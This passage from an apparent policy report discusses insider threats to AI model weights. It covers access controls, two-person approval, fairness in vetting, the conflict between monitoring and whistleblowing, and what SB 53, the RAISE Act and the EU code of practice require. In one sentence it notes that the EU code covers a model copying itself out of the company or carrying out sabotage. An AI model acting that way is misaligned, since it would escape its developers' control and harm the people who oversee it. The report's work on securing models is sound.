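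Some people, including the engineers who train the model and run the servers, must have access to the weights. Access lists can't protect a company from them, but the other controls still apply. An engineer may need to start a model on 1,000 machines without ever needing to send its weights to an outside address. The few people who can change the controls are harder to guard against. A company can require a second person to approve such changes and keep the records where neither person can alter them. These measures make theft harder but don't rule it out.

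Controls can cause suspicion and resentment, as Hannah's interviews and the experience of the China Initiative suggest. A rule that applies to everyone is less insulting than an investigation of employees with foreign ties, so Anthropic's recommendation that controls cover even the chief executive also helps reduce resentment. Technical limits, such as a cap on outgoing data, involve less judgement of character than vetting and work the same way wherever an engineer was born. Investigators who look into foreign contacts will question some groups far more than others.

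Close monitoring may discourage whistleblowing, because employees who think the company reads every message may not tell a regulator about a safety problem. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and widened its internal reporting channels in early 2026, and California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers. These protections only partly reassure someone who wants to stay anonymous. The conflict is mild for model weights, because exposing misconduct doesn't require publishing them, and a company can watch for large transfers without reading anyone's messages. It is much more serious for algorithmic insights, because to stop those from leaking, a company has to monitor the same documents and conversations that a whistleblower would use as evidence.

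### What the law requires

Trade-secret law encourages companies to take reasonable measures to keep their secrets, but a company can meet that standard without making a file hard to copy. Newer AI safety laws address model weights and insiders more directly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has largely the same text. Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. A company could comply while stating openly that it does not protect its weights against engineers who have access to them.

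These laws could even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises little is less likely to be fined for falling short. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Still, publishing the frameworks lets customers, investors and legislators compare companies, and a fine for breaking a modest promise is better than no penalty.

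The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign it, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, must "protect against insider threats", including attempts by a model to copy itself out of the company or carry out sabotage. They must also describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The passage on insiders doesn't specify a RAND level or how capable an insider the company must be able to stop, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders would satisfy it.

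Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report to regulators on insider risk in a confidential annex. It would cover how they vet staff, how many security violations they have recorded, how many people have each level of access, and what monitoring and blocks are in place. A regulator could then see whether 50 or 5,000 people can reach a company's weights, without the company disclosing this to potential thieves.

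Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If an engineer copied a model's weights and sold them abroad, the company might not have to report the theft under that provision until someone was injured or killed as a result.
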